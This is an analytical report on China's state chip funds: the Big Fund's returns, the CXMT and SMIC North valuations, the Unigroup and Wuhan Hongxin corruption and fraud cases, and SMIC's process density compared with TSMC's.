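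Technical results test the learning view against the access view more directly. If yields and costs on advanced nodes kept improving after the export controls tightened, experience partly made up for lost access. If improvement stopped where the imported machines reached their limits, that would support the access view. But good results would not show that the state's money produced them. A rich country with a huge electronics industry would have had some chipmakers anyway, and the controls themselves gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic suppliers. Measuring the funds' effect means estimating what would have happened without them, and there may not be a single answer. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries but still reduced companies' economic performance.

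China has both limited access to foreign technology and heavy state direction, so it is hard to tell from China alone which one holds back its chip industry. Other countries' programmes can help to separate the two explanations. An American ally with a state-funded chip programme usually has good access to foreign technology, and if the programme fails despite that access, lack of access doesn't explain the failure. A country that caught up despite heavy state direction would count against Harjani's account.

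The last question is which input most limits AI chip production. If it remains HBM, then under the learning view, CXMT's output should rise and its costs should fall as state-backed factories gain experience. Under the access view, the main concern is which bonding and etching machines CXMT can still import, and under the waste view, it is how many local governments are paying for their own memory factories.

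## Whether the Big Fund has made money

The Big Fund's first phase has made money, at least on paper. The second probably has too, as long as the share price of the memory maker CXMT holds up. The amounts are harder to establish because the fund doesn't appear to publish a rate of return, so outsiders have to work one out from the filings of companies it deals with.

### Multiples, rates of return and paper gains

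The simplest measure of a fund's success is its multiple of money, which is the sum of what investors have received so far and the value of what the fund still holds, divided by what investors put in. A fund that turns 10 billion yuan into 20 billion has a multiple of 2, whether it takes five years or twenty.

The internal rate of return (IRR) takes time into account. It is the annual rate r that satisfies

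sum of C_t ÷ (1 + r)^t = 0,

where C_t is the cash flow in year t, negative when investors pay in and positive when they receive money. The value of the remaining holdings counts as a final receipt. If there is one payment in and one payment out T years later, then r = (multiple)^(1/T) − 1. Doubling the money in five years is a return of 14.9% a year, and doubling it in ten is 7.2%.

A gain is realised when the fund sells the holding for cash. Until then it is a paper gain, based on a market price or an appraiser's estimate that can fall before the fund sells.

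### Phase I's accounts

The best evidence on Phase I as a whole is a summary of its accounts in the SMIC North filing by SMIC (中芯国际). Phase I made a net profit of 18.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 26.6 billion in 2024, and had net assets of 198.3 billion at the end of 2024. These figures are unaudited, and the summary doesn't separate realised gains from paper ones.

Net assets grew by 13.6 billion yuan in 2024, almost exactly 13.0 billion less than the year's profit. The most likely explanation is a dividend of that size. Adding it back to net assets gives 211.3 billion yuan, which is 1.52 times the 138.72 billion that Phase I raised, or 2.14 times its registered capital of 98.72 billion. Which multiple is more accurate depends on what happened to the 40 billion yuan difference between the two capital figures.

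Phase I had five years from late 2014 to invest its money, so the average yuan had been invested for perhaps eight years by the end of 2024. On that assumption, the return was between 5% and 10% a year, and any dividends before 2024 would raise it. The CSI 300, an index of large mainland Chinese shares, returned roughly 4% a year over the same eight years, including dividends. Ten-year Chinese government bonds yielded about 3% in 2016. Phase I therefore did slightly better than the CSI 300 on the low estimate and much better on the high one.

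Little of this seems to have reached the shareholders in cash. If Phase I paid out its entire December 2025 capital reduction at face value (18 billion yuan), that and the apparent dividend would total 31 billion yuan, or 22% of the money raised. But Phase I's investing activities brought in a net 16.4 billion yuan in 2024, so it was selling considerably more than it bought.

### One holding from purchase to exchange

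Phase I's gain on SMIC North can be calculated because both the amount it invested and the sale price are known. Phase I committed 10.4 billion yuan in two rounds, in 2016 and 2017, and acquired 32% of the company. In June 2026, SMIC completed its purchase of 49% of SMIC North, including Phase I's stake, for 40.6 billion yuan. Cao (2026) describes the deal as the largest acquisition ever on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Phase I's share of the price was 26.5 billion yuan, paid in 357 million new SMIC shares, which raised its total holding in SMIC to 8.66%.

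The Big Fund's investment in SMIC North was worth 2.55 times what the fund put in, based on an appraisal as of the end of August 2025. If the average date of the investment was mid-2017, the return was about 12% a year, and a year's error in that date would change the result by about one and a half percentage points. The investment comfortably beat the Chinese market, where the CSI 300 rose from about 3,700 to about 4,500 over the same period, or roughly 2.5% a year before dividends. It did far worse than the PHLX index of American-listed chip companies, which rose more than fivefold, though the fund was never meant to buy chip shares outside China.

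The 26.5 billion yuan is also only one of several plausible values for the stake.

| Basis for the value | Value of the 32% stake (billion yuan) | Multiple | Return a year since mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A co-investor's accounts, end of 2024 | at most 12.7 | 1.2 | 3% |
| SMIC North's net assets, August 2025 | 13.4 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Appraisal used in the deal, August 2025 | 26.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| New SMIC shares at their recent average price, September 2025 | 33.1 | 3.2 | 15% |
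| The same shares a quarter cheaper, end of November 2026 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 10% |

The co-investor in the first row is a Beijing chip fund that sold 9% of SMIC North in the same deal. In its audited accounts for 2024, the fund valued all its long-term assets, including this stake, at 3.57 billion yuan. SMIC then gave it shares worth 7.46 billion yuan for the stake alone. The appraiser had valued SMIC North at almost twice its net assets by comparing it with similar companies. About four fifths of Phase I's gain comes from that premium over net assets.

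The fourth row is higher because SMIC issued the shares at 74.20 yuan, a fifth below their average price over the previous 120 trading days. One of SMIC's directors is a vice-president of the fund, so the purchase counted as a related-party transaction and that director had to abstain from the board's vote. These facts don't make the price improper, but they make it weaker evidence of value than the price in a cash sale to an outsider would have been. Phase I can't sell the new shares for 12 months.

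The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. Chinese shares don't necessarily follow American ones, but the last row of the table shows what an equal fall from the September 2025 average would do. The profit would drop from 22.7 billion yuan to 14.5 billion, and the annual return from 15% to 10%, partly because more time would have passed. SMIC's shares would have to drop to about 29 yuan before Phase I lost money on this investment.

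### The sales of 2026

The Big Fund has also been selling directly on the stock market. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), a digest of reporting by Caixin, lists several sales announced or completed since February 2026. The fund planned to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, a programmable-chip designer in which it held 5.73%, and up to 3% of National Silicon Industry Group, a Shanghai silicon-wafer maker in which it held 15.49%. It cut its stake in Centec, which designs chips for network switches, from 14.6% to 14%, and its stake in the wireless-chip designer Telink from 6.93% to 5.97%.

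The fund sold about 4% of its Centec shares and 14% of its Telink shares. Even at Anlogic, where it planned to sell the largest share of its stake, it would keep nearly two thirds. These sales seem too small to support Caixin's interpretation that a decade of subsidy was ending and companies would have to stand on their own. Investors gave Caixin a more modest explanation, that the first two phases are old enough for the fund to start collecting returns and that Phase III will concentrate on chokepoints. Anlogic only partly fits this explanation, since it expected to lose 230–280 million yuan in 2025 on falling revenue.

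### CXMT and YMTC

For Phase II, CXMT matters more than all these sales together. It listed in Shanghai on 27 July 2026 at an offer price of 8.66 yuan a share, and its stock rose more than 460% on the first day. China Securities Journal's *长鑫科技上市首日A股放量普涨* (2026) reported that CXMT became the most valuable company on the mainland exchanges.

TrendForce puts Phase II's direct stake in CXMT at 8.73%, which is probably the figure from before the IPO. According to CXMT's prospectus notice, the company issued 6.69 billion new shares, 10% of the enlarged total, and no existing shareholder sold. Phase II's stake would therefore have fallen to about 7.9%, or 7.7% if the underwriters used their full option for extra shares.

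Phase II would own about 5.25 billion CXMT shares in either case. These were worth 45.5 billion yuan at the offer price and around 255 billion after the first day's rise. Phase II raised 204 billion for all its investments, so at the higher price its holdings were worth at least 1.25 times that on paper, whatever it paid for the CXMT shares and even if everything else it owned was worthless.

Phase II's profit depends heavily on CXMT's share price. The CXMT stake alone covers Phase II's capital only while the shares trade above about 39 yuan, a fifth below their first-day level. A fall of a quarter, like that of the PHLX index, would reduce the stake's value to 191 billion yuan. Phase II would then break even only if its other investments were worth at least 13 billion yuan, which they almost certainly are.

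Phase II also could not collect 255 billion yuan by selling its stake. Chinese company law bars holders of pre-flotation shares from selling them for a year after listing, and a first-day price reflects trading in only a small part of the company. CXMT (2026) expected to raise 57.9 billion yuan in its flotation, which went to the company and not to the fund. At the first-day price, Phase II's stake was worth more than four times that amount.

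YMTC, which makes flash memory, could be nearly as important. TrendForce cites reports that Phase I holds 11.97% of it and Phase II 11.38%, and noted in August 2026 that YMTC was also turning to the capital markets. If it also issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the two phases would together keep about 21%, worth about 21 billion yuan for every 100 billion yuan of YMTC's market value. Without a market price, any gain on YMTC can only be estimated.

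### How much profit says about success

A return of 5–10% a year for Phase I is some evidence against the strongest version of the view that the fund wasted its money. It is much weaker evidence that the money has produced advanced chips, because a Chinese chip company can become valuable for many reasons other than technical progress.

China's listed memory companies made a combined profit of more than 100 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and the most obvious reason is scarcity. Yicai Global's *China’s Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026) attributes the profit to an AI-driven rise in memory prices. Any company with a working factory benefits from a shortage. CXMT still had to make memory that people would buy, which is an achievement, but its factory would be worth much less in a glut.

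Home demand has a similar effect, because export controls and official pressure to buy Chinese give domestic suppliers customers they might not win in open competition. A company's profits can therefore depend more on its being Chinese than on the quality of its products. A profitable holding may also have little to do with frontier AI. SMIC North, for example, concentrates on mature processes. Its profit rose 32% in 2025 to 2.22 billion yuan while revenue grew by less than 1%, and SMIC expects further improvement partly because the old machines will soon be fully depreciated. In the first quarter of 2026, SMIC North's profit fell by nearly a fifth as demand from smartphone makers weakened.

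The state also influences the share prices that determine the fund's paper gains. Luo, Song and Xie (2023), in *国家产业投资基金与企业价值*, compared how the value of chip companies changed after the Big Fund invested in them with how it changed at companies the fund had not yet backed or never backed. They found that the fund's entry significantly raised a company's value by making finance easier to obtain and increasing the market's confidence. Easier finance may help a company make better chips. But if investors pay more for a share simply because the fund owns it, part of the fund's paper profit comes from its own presence and might disappear when it tries to sell. In the weeks around CXMT's listing, central state-owned companies were also buying shares to steady a falling market, according to China Securities Journal.

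State-backed investors may also do well because they get into deals that others can't. Wang (2026), in *一级市场现繁荣周期 超级回报从何而来*, quotes an industry insider who thinks that many state investors' direct investments outperformed commercial funds in 2026. The insider's explanation was that once everybody agrees on which few companies are the stars, returns depend on who gets to invest in them. On this account, a high return reflects good connections at least as much as good judgement.

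### Costs and gains outside the fund

The Big Fund's accounts leave out most of what the rest of the state spends. A city may give a fab cheap land, and a state bank may lend to it below the market rate. Both raise the fab's profits and the value of the fund's shares in it, but the city or the bank bears the cost. If the fab fails, their losses don't appear in the fund's return. When Unigroup defaulted, for example, its banks and bondholders lost money.

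SMIC North illustrates how a tax concession can become a profit for the fund. The company's profits before and after tax were identical in 2024 and 2025, so it recorded no income tax in either year, because of either a tax exemption or earlier losses. The price SMIC paid valued the company at about 37 times its 2025 profit. If SMIC North had paid tax at China's standard rate of 25% and a buyer had still offered 37 times its profit, Phase I's stake would have been worth 6.6 billion yuan less, a difference equal to 41% of Phase I's gain. This is only a rough estimate, because the appraiser didn't necessarily value the company by its profit.

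At CXMT, by contrast, the fund's accounts understate what the state gained. China Money Network's *Chinese Province Sees $248 Billion Windfall from CXMT Listing* (2026) reports that Anhui Province holds 40% of the company, largely through investment companies in its capital, Hefei. That stake was worth about 1.3 trillion yuan after the first day of trading, five times as much as Phase II's. (The dollars in the headline appear to be Singapore dollars.) Li's *从长鑫科技看地方国资硬科技产业培育* (2026), a study for the credit-rating company Dagong, describes how Hefei kept investing through downturns in the memory market for more than a decade. The province's gain would cover the losses on many failed fabs in other cities, but only if the province were willing to pay for them.

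Li doubts that other places can repeat Hefei's success. Hefei had strong public finances, an existing industrial base, a professional investment team and rules that protected officials from blame when an investment failed. Cities without these advantages may bear the costs of the same policy without the gains. CXMT's flotation shows that patient state investment can earn very high returns, but it reveals little about the average return, because memory projects that fail before their plants open never reach the stock market.

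### Patience and the need to sell

Beijing has adopted "patient capital" as a slogan for investment that accepts more risk and waits longer for returns. *Patient Capital Pays Off* (Zhang, 2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, presents CXMT as proof that it works. In July 2026 the Communist Party's main theoretical journal ran three commentaries in a row calling for more of it. *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) connects the commentaries with a new 5 billion yuan chip fund from China Life, the country's largest life insurer. Chip companies have started their own 3.91 billion yuan fund under the same slogan, according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026).

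The Big Fund's design discourages patient investment, since its shareholders expect returns and its first two phases have deadlines for selling. The easiest holdings to sell are in companies that have become profitable, often by making mature chips. A maker of lithography equipment may lose money for another ten years, so a manager under pressure to show returns has a reason to avoid it. Phase III's longer timetable reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

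Even if high share prices prove little about technology, they let the fund sell old holdings and reinvest the proceeds, so it may last for decades. A grant programme needs a new budget each time. If the learning view is right that chipmaking takes many years of losses, being able to continue is valuable in itself.

So far, the recycled money is small compared with the new money. Phase III's 344 billion yuan averages about 34 billion a year over ten years, and Phase I's net cash from investments in 2024 would have covered just under half of one year of that. Phase I's cash is also recycled only if its owners choose to reinvest what they receive. The Ministry of Finance's part of the December 2025 capital reduction was about 6.6 billion yuan, a ninth of the 60 billion it has promised to Phase III. Recycled money could become more significant after July 2027, when Phase II can start selling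 its CXMT shares. The proceeds would cover more than a year of Phase III's spending at the offer price, or more than seven years at the first-day price.

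## Corruption, fraud and failed projects

Bribery among a fund's managers does not mean that the fund lost money, and much of the money lost in Chinese chipmaking was not the Big Fund's. The best-documented cases of corruption, fraud and failure involve the fund's managers, the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, and a factory in Wuhan that never made a chip.

### The Big Fund investigations

In September 2021 Chinese authorities audited companies the Big Fund had invested in. TechNode (2022), citing Caixin's sources, reported that the corruption investigations of July 2022 followed this audit. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's anti-corruption body, conducted the investigations. It usually announces only that it suspects someone of "serious violations of discipline and laws", which tends to mean corruption. If it finds evidence of a crime, it can expel the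 person from the party and pass the case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges.

By September 2022 at least seven people connected with the fund were under investigation.

| Person | Post | Investigation became known |
|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | Head of Sino IC Capital, the fund's manager, 2014–2020 | July 2022 |
| Ding Wenwu | President of the Big Fund | July 2022 |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at Hongtai, which ran a sub-fund | July 2022 |
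| Yang Zhengfan | Deputy manager at Sino IC Capital | July 2022 |
| Du Yang | Former director at Sino IC Capital | August 2022 |
| Liu Yang | Former manager at Sino IC Capital | August 2022 |
| Ren Kai | Vice-president of Sino IC Capital | September 2022 |

Reports disagree about some of these posts. An earlier TechNode article (2022) placed Ding at Sino IC Capital, while South China Morning Post's *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* called Lu the fund's former chief executive. The table follows Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022) for both men. The distinction matters because the fund's board set strategy and approved major projects, while Sino IC Capital, where most of the people under investigation worked, carried out the investments.

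Lu's case has the most published detail. In January 2023 the commission expelled him from the party for taking bribes, embezzling funds and abusing his position, and handed him over to prosecutors. Cao adds in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* that Lu had bought and decorated company properties for his own enjoyment. The authorities had not disclosed any outcome for Ding, Wang or Ren by then, and no verdict on Ding or Lu seems to have appeared since. The published accusations don't appear to include any sums, so outsiders can't tell how much the fund lost or which investments were corrupt.

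The opportunities for corruption are easier to see. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reports that Yang sat on the boards of at least ten listed chip companies, and that chip companies rushed to offer the fund's executives directorships and financial incentives. Investors often appoint directors to the boards of companies they partly own, but a fund executive who gains personally from a company has a conflict of interest when that company next asks the fund for money.

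### Tsinghua Unigroup

Unigroup began as a business of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhao Weiguo, a Tsinghua electronics graduate who had made money in energy and real estate, bought a large stake through his own company in 2010 and moved Unigroup into chips. By 2019 Unigroup had bought more than 20 businesses, and its assets had grown from 1.3 billion yuan to 297.8 billion.

*Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (Qin, 2025) lists Unigroup's biggest deals. Unigroup paid 16.2 billion yuan for the phone-chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA, US$2.5 billion for 51% of the networking company H3C, and €2.27 billion for the French company Linxens, which makes connectors for chips. Together these cost about 50 billion yuan.

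Tsinghua Unigroup funded much of its buying with short-term debt, but the businesses it bought would take many years to pay for themselves, so it had to keep replacing old loans with new ones. This worked as long as lenders believed Tsinghua University would support the company. The university began to withdraw from Unigroup in 2018, and from March 2019 the company could no longer issue bonds. It defaulted in November 2020 and entered a bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021 with more than 200 billion yuan of debt.

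Two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, led the takeover, which Zhao tried to challenge. The new owners received all of Unigroup's shares on 11 July 2022. Five days later, the authorities took Zhao into custody, along with his business partner Li Luyuan and Diao Shijing, a former industry ministry official who had been Unigroup's co-president. They later released Diao.

On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin Province sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve. Yicai Global's *China Hands Suspended Death Sentence to Chipmaker Unigroup’s Former Boss* explains that the sentence becomes life imprisonment if he commits no further offence in that time. The court found three kinds of crime, which Cui (2025), in *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*, describes:

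- Between 2018 and 2021, Zhao arranged for a company of Li's to buy property cheaply that Unigroup should have bought, which took over 470 million yuan of state assets.
- Between 2014 and 2021, he gave profitable business to associates or overpaid their companies for construction and management services, which cost the state over 890 million yuan.
- In 2019 he had a listed company lease projects to one of Li's companies far below the market price, at a cost of over 46 million yuan.

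The total is about 1.41 billion yuan. The court said that Zhao had returned everything he embezzled, so the final loss was smaller.

According to Qin, these crimes mainly involved a science park in Beijing and buildings next to the factory of the flash-memory maker YMTC. None concerned a chip investment, and the sums total less than 1% of the debt Unigroup could not pay. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) places the case within the crackdown centred on the Big Fund, which had backed Unigroup, but Zhao's crimes don't explain Unigroup's collapse. The company had borrowed too much for too short a time, which an honest chairman could also have done.

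Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin told the South China Morning Post that companies like Unigroup had come to expect "an endless supply of money". That expectation is an example of a soft budget constraint, although the rescue Unigroup seems to have counted on did not save its owners. Its businesses survived, and Xiao's *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* describes the restructured group as less ambitious.

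### Wuhan Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) was founded in November 2017. A Beijing company promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90% of it, and the government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, paid 200 million for the rest. The Chinese business site 36Kr investigated HSMC in January 2021 and found that the founders had never paid their share. The article is no longer on the site, but Gan, in *Out of bargaining chips*, and Boyd, in *Billion Dollar Heist*, give English versions.

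One founder of HSMC, Bao Enbao, used the name of his family's driver and carried business cards that identified him as a vice-president of TSMC. He had only finished primary school, and neither of his two main partners had worked in semiconductors. They nevertheless promised to make 14 nm chips and then 7 nm chips, when SMIC's best process was 14 nm. When an employee asked why HSMC did not start with something easier, Bao answered that a 65 nm project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14 nm project 120 billion.

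The district wanted a success like YMTC, which was in a rival district of Wuhan, and in early 2019 it put another 8 billion yuan into HSMC. HSMC then used high salaries to recruit real engineers, most notably Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC. Chiang's reputation persuaded ASML to sell HSMC a DUV lithography machine capable of 7 nm production. The Wuhan government called it the only such machine in mainland China, but an industry source told Caixin that SMIC had about ten.

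HSMC celebrated the machine's arrival in December 2019. A month later it mortgaged the machine to a local bank for 580 million yuan. The loan documents described the machine as new and unused. By then a court had stopped construction in a dispute over payments to a contractor. The building had an uneven floor, and workers had to raise the ceiling before the machine would fit. The main contractor, which had never built a chip factory, owed its workers 50 million yuan in wages, and they stormed the district government's offices just before the Chinese New Year.

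Chiang left in the summer of 2020, and the district took over HSMC that November. In February 2021 the company, which had never begun production, told its remaining staff to resign.

### The 128 billion yuan that HSMC did not lose

HSMC planned to invest 128 billion yuan ($18.5 billion), but Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reports that 112.3 billion of it never arrived, which leaves 15.7 billion. 36Kr found a similar figure, 15.3 billion, in the city's records for the end of 2019. Accounts of HSMC often call it an $18.5 billion failure, as Caixin's headline does, but that figure is the planned investment.

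It is less clear how much of the smaller sum disappeared. 36Kr estimated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan in cash in mid-2020, when it had little more than 10 million. But the sources of cash that 36Kr names total only about 9.5 billion: 8.2 billion from the district, 700 million from a bank loan through the contractor, and 580 million from the mortgage. The city's 15.3 billion may therefore include promised money or work that HSMC had not paid for. The 8.2 billion is a safer measure of what the public put at risk, and the district got the land and the unfinished buildings in return.

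HSMC is also weak evidence about the Big Fund. Hubei Province listed it as a key project, but its public money came from the district. It never qualified for national support, partly because it had not completed the land purchase and environmental report for its second stage.

### How common failure is

HSMC was one of several large chip projects that failed in China. A commonly cited count is six between 2019 and 2021, including a US$3 billion factory in Nanjing that went bankrupt and a US$10 billion project in Chengdu that shut down after two years. The Chengdu project belonged to a venture with GlobalFoundries, one of the world's largest foundries, so inexperience or fraud can't explain every case.

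Calculating a failure rate from these six failures would require knowing how many large projects started. The research firm CB Insights counted new chip projects in more than 29 Chinese cities in the first half of 2020 alone, but many of these were probably much smaller. The count of failures is also probably too low. An investor told 36Kr that local governments that discover a fraud tend to absorb the losses and stop talking about it.

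The evidence on government guidance funds is more systematic. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, uses a commercial investment database to count 1,849 such funds by 2021, with a combined target of 10.18 trillion yuan. Only 26% had reached their target, and only 34% had made even one investment. But 61% were still raising money, so the 26% is not a success rate, and the database may miss some investments. The funds also cover every favoured industry, from medicine to software. Phase I of the Big Fund did better than most, raising about 16% more than its target of 120 billion yuan.

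Wei and colleagues interviewed investors and a government adviser to find out why so many funds fell short. The best private investors could raise money elsewhere and did not want the conditions attached to a local government's money, such as investing only within its borders. Weaker investors accepted the conditions but struggled to attract other capital. Local leaders also move on after a few years, and their successors prefer to announce new funds. Shenzhen, one of China's richest cities, closed 19 inactive sub-funds and took back 5.72 billion yuan.

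Money that a fund announced but never raised doesn't count as a loss. Because of these shortfalls, announced totals overstate both how much China spends and how much it wastes. Dividing China's chip output by the announced budgets therefore makes the spending look less effective than it was.

### The size of the losses

For scale, the Big Fund's three phases have raised about 687 billion yuan, although most of the money in the table below was not the fund's.

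| Item | Billion yuan | Compared with 687 billion | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from Zhao's crimes, as found by the court | 1.4 | 0.2% | Unigroup, other state owners and a listed company |
| District money paid into HSMC | 8.2 | 1.2% | Dongxihu district |
| 36Kr's estimate of HSMC's missing cash | 12.4 | 1.8% | Mostly public money, as far as is known |
| Unigroup's debt at its restructuring | over 200 | over 29% | Banks, bondholders and other creditors |

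Only the top row is a loss that a court has established. The two HSMC rows overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Unigroup's debt is an upper limit on what its creditors could have lost, since the group still owned working businesses.

The proven losses are small, but they are a minimum because they exclude bribes paid to the fund's managers and any fraud that local governments have concealed. A tenth of the 343 billion yuan in the first two phases would be 34 billion, about 24 times the amount the court found in Zhao's case. Hidden losses could be that large, but nothing published so far comes close to proving it.

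If the waste view is right, the people responsible for failures should go on to receive more state money. The evidence for this is mixed. Zhao lost his company and his freedom, but Gan reports that Bao was still managing a dozen other chip projects after HSMC collapsed.

### Theft, fraud and bad selection

Theft, fraud and bad selection affect a country's chip output differently. Theft takes some of the money from a project that otherwise goes ahead. Inflated construction bills made YMTC's buildings more expensive, but the company still became China's leading maker of flash memory. Fraud like HSMC's takes nearly all the money and leaves nothing that works, though it usually ends when the money runs out. Bad selection, in which honest managers back a weak company or an unsuitable project, can continue for many years because nobody has committed a crime.

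To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state spends 100 billion yuan, and each billion spent well would add one unit of chipmaking capacity. If managers steal 2% of the budget, the country loses 2 units. If 5% goes to sham projects, it loses about 5 more. If 40% goes to honest companies that achieve half of what better ones would have, it loses about 20. Managers would have to steal a fifth of the budget to do as much damage as choosing the weaker companies did.

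Unigroup is probably the best real example. It spent roughly 50 billion yuan on its three biggest purchases, about 35 times the loss from Zhao's crimes. The money went to existing companies rather than new factories. The purchases had some value, since Spreadtrum and RDA became UNISOC, the largest independent maker of phone chips in mainland China. But none of the three deals added a fab or a source of HBM, so they did little for AI compute.

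Corruption and bad selection are hard to separate, however. If a manager takes 10 million yuan to approve a 1 billion yuan investment in a company that deserves none, a court may record a bribe of 10 million while the country loses most of a billion. The lack of public detail about Lu's case therefore makes the damage hard to estimate. It could be far greater than the alleged bribes themselves if they influenced which companies the fund backed, or close to zero if they only bought faster approval for good projects.

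Failed projects waste engineers' time as well as money. HSMC employed more than 400 people at its peak and doubled some salaries to keep them. A consulting firm run by the brother of one of HSMC's leaders hired engineers from YMTC and Taiwanese chipmakers, then paid them to write presentations about their previous employers' technology. Some of these people later returned to useful work, including Chiang, who became vice-chairman of SMIC within months of leaving HSMC.

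The effect on AI compute also depends on which stage of production the lost money was meant for. With HBM as the binding constraint, a much smaller fraud at a company developing memory-bonding machines could reduce AI compute more than the loss of HSMC's logic chips.

### Correction or excessive caution

The prosecutions can be read as a sign that the system corrects itself. In October 2020 China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, complained that companies with no experience had "blindly taken on projects". It told local governments to assess risks better and warned that those who finance a failed project would be held responsible. The audit of the Big Fund's investments came a year later. Stewart Randall of Intralink told the South China Morning Post that the scandals might lead China to concentrate its money on companies that deserve it. According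 to Boyd's translation, the solar and electric-car industries had similar frauds in their subsidised early years and went on to lead the world.

The correction was slow, though. Zhao's offences began in 2014, but the authorities did not detain him until 2022, after Unigroup had gone bankrupt. Lu had left Sino IC Capital almost two years before his investigation became public. The scandal did not make the state less willing to spend. Less than two years after the first investigations, the state set up Phase III, the largest phase, which Lim (2024), in *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development*, took as a sign of greater commitment.

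Others worry that the crackdown will make managers too careful. An investment executive told Wei and colleagues that local governments like to boast about the size of their funds but hold back from large investments because they fear being accused of mismanaging state assets if they lose money. A rule that holds officials responsible for every large loss adds to this fear because it treats honest failure much like fraud. A fund that expects most of its riskier investments to fail can't work if each failure threatens its manager's career. Hefei was an exception because its rules protected officials from blame.

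The Big Fund slowed its investing for some months. *China's Chip Industry Could Be Shaken Up by State Fund Chief's Probe* (Qian, 2022) reported fears across the industry when the investigation of Ding became public. The fund then made few investments until early 2023. *China's Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor 'Big Fund' Gets New Chief* (Caixin, 2023) reported that Zhang Xin, an industry ministry official, replaced Ding that March. The pause was short, as the fund put about 13 billion yuan into YMTC that year and 14.56 billion into a sister company of CXMT. But both investments went to groups that already had working factories, which a manager afraid of investigators would also have chosen.

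## What state-backed Chinese chipmakers can now make

YMTC is now one of the world's five biggest makers of flash memory, and CXMT is one of the five biggest makers of DRAM. The Big Fund invested heavily in both companies' groups in the year after the 2022 investigations. SMIC makes processors of a kind TSMC introduced about five years earlier. Chinese companies are much weaker in HBM and weakest in lithography, where none is known to sell a machine that could print an advanced chip. The Big Fund has backed nearly every layer of the industry. TrendForce lists SMIC, YMTC, the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu, and the toolmaker Naura among the fund's Phase I investments.

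The lags in this table are rough. They run from the leaders' first volume production of something comparable to the Chinese company's.

| Layer | China's best, late 2026 | World's best | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC's N+3 process | TSMC's N3P and N2 | At least 5 years |
| DRAM | CXMT's DDR5 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | 2–5 years |
| HBM | CXMT's HBM3E, starting limited production | HBM4 | 3–4 years |
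| Flash memory | YMTC | Samsung, SK Hynix | Little or none |
| Packaging | Two large dies with HBM | TSMC's larger packages | 3–4 years |
| Lithography | A DUV machine in testing | ASML's EUV machines | Over 15 years |

### SMIC's logic processes

SMIC names its advanced processes by counting up from its 14 nm process, as N+1, N+2 and so on. N+2 first appeared in 2023, in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. Heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats a common view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's N7. Two years later Huawei released the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of that chip, found that it uses a denser process, N+3, which is still "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

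The most detailed public measurements come from a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Ahmad and Wagner calculated density from the size of two standard circuits, which makes different companies' processes comparable.

| SMIC process | Million transistors per mm² | First product | Similar TSMC process | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
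| N+2 | about 93 | 2023 | N7 (2018) | 5 years |
| N+3 | 113 | 2025 | N6 (2020) | 5 years |
| N+4 (projected) | 138 | perhaps 2028 | N5 (2020) | 8 years |

The N+2 figure is estimated from the size of its circuit cells, which are about 10% larger in each direction than those of N+3. SMIC has not announced an N+4 process, so that figure is what Ahmad and Wagner think it could achieve. The N+4 date assumes that Epoch AI is right to expect the process in a Huawei AI chip due in late 2028. The five-year lag for N+3 slightly understates how far SMIC trails TSMC. TSMC introduced N6 as a cheaper alternative in the same year as the denser N5, so its best process had already passed N+3's density by 2020.

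Nvidia's newest chips use TSMC's N3P process, which has 224 million transistors per square millimetre according to Epoch AI. An N3P die holds about twice as many transistors as a SMIC die of the same size. Epoch AI expects this ratio to stay near two until 2030, even if SMIC falls more years behind, because TSMC's density now rises slowly too.

Intel's latest laptop processors use a denser process overall than SMIC's N+3, and they receive power from the back of the chip, which SMIC cannot yet do. The finest wires on N+3 are closer together, at 32.5 nm compared with Intel's 36 nm. But these wires only connect transistors within a small cell, so their spacing alone can make SMIC look much more advanced than it is.

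The chips also perform worse than their density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner report that Huawei's fastest phone core uses 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on 1 watt, so Apple's core does more than five times as much work per watt. Some of this advantage comes from Apple's designs and some from TSMC's newer processes, but the teardown doesn't show how much comes from each.

SMIC's co-founder Xie Zhifeng takes a more favourable view in *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). Xie thinks China's logic chips perform like 7 nm and 5 nm chips, and that reaching the required performance matters more than the process's name. This view is reasonable for a buyer with plenty of electricity, who can use more chips to do the same work, but it is less helpful for a country short of chips.

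### Printing fine lines with DUV machines

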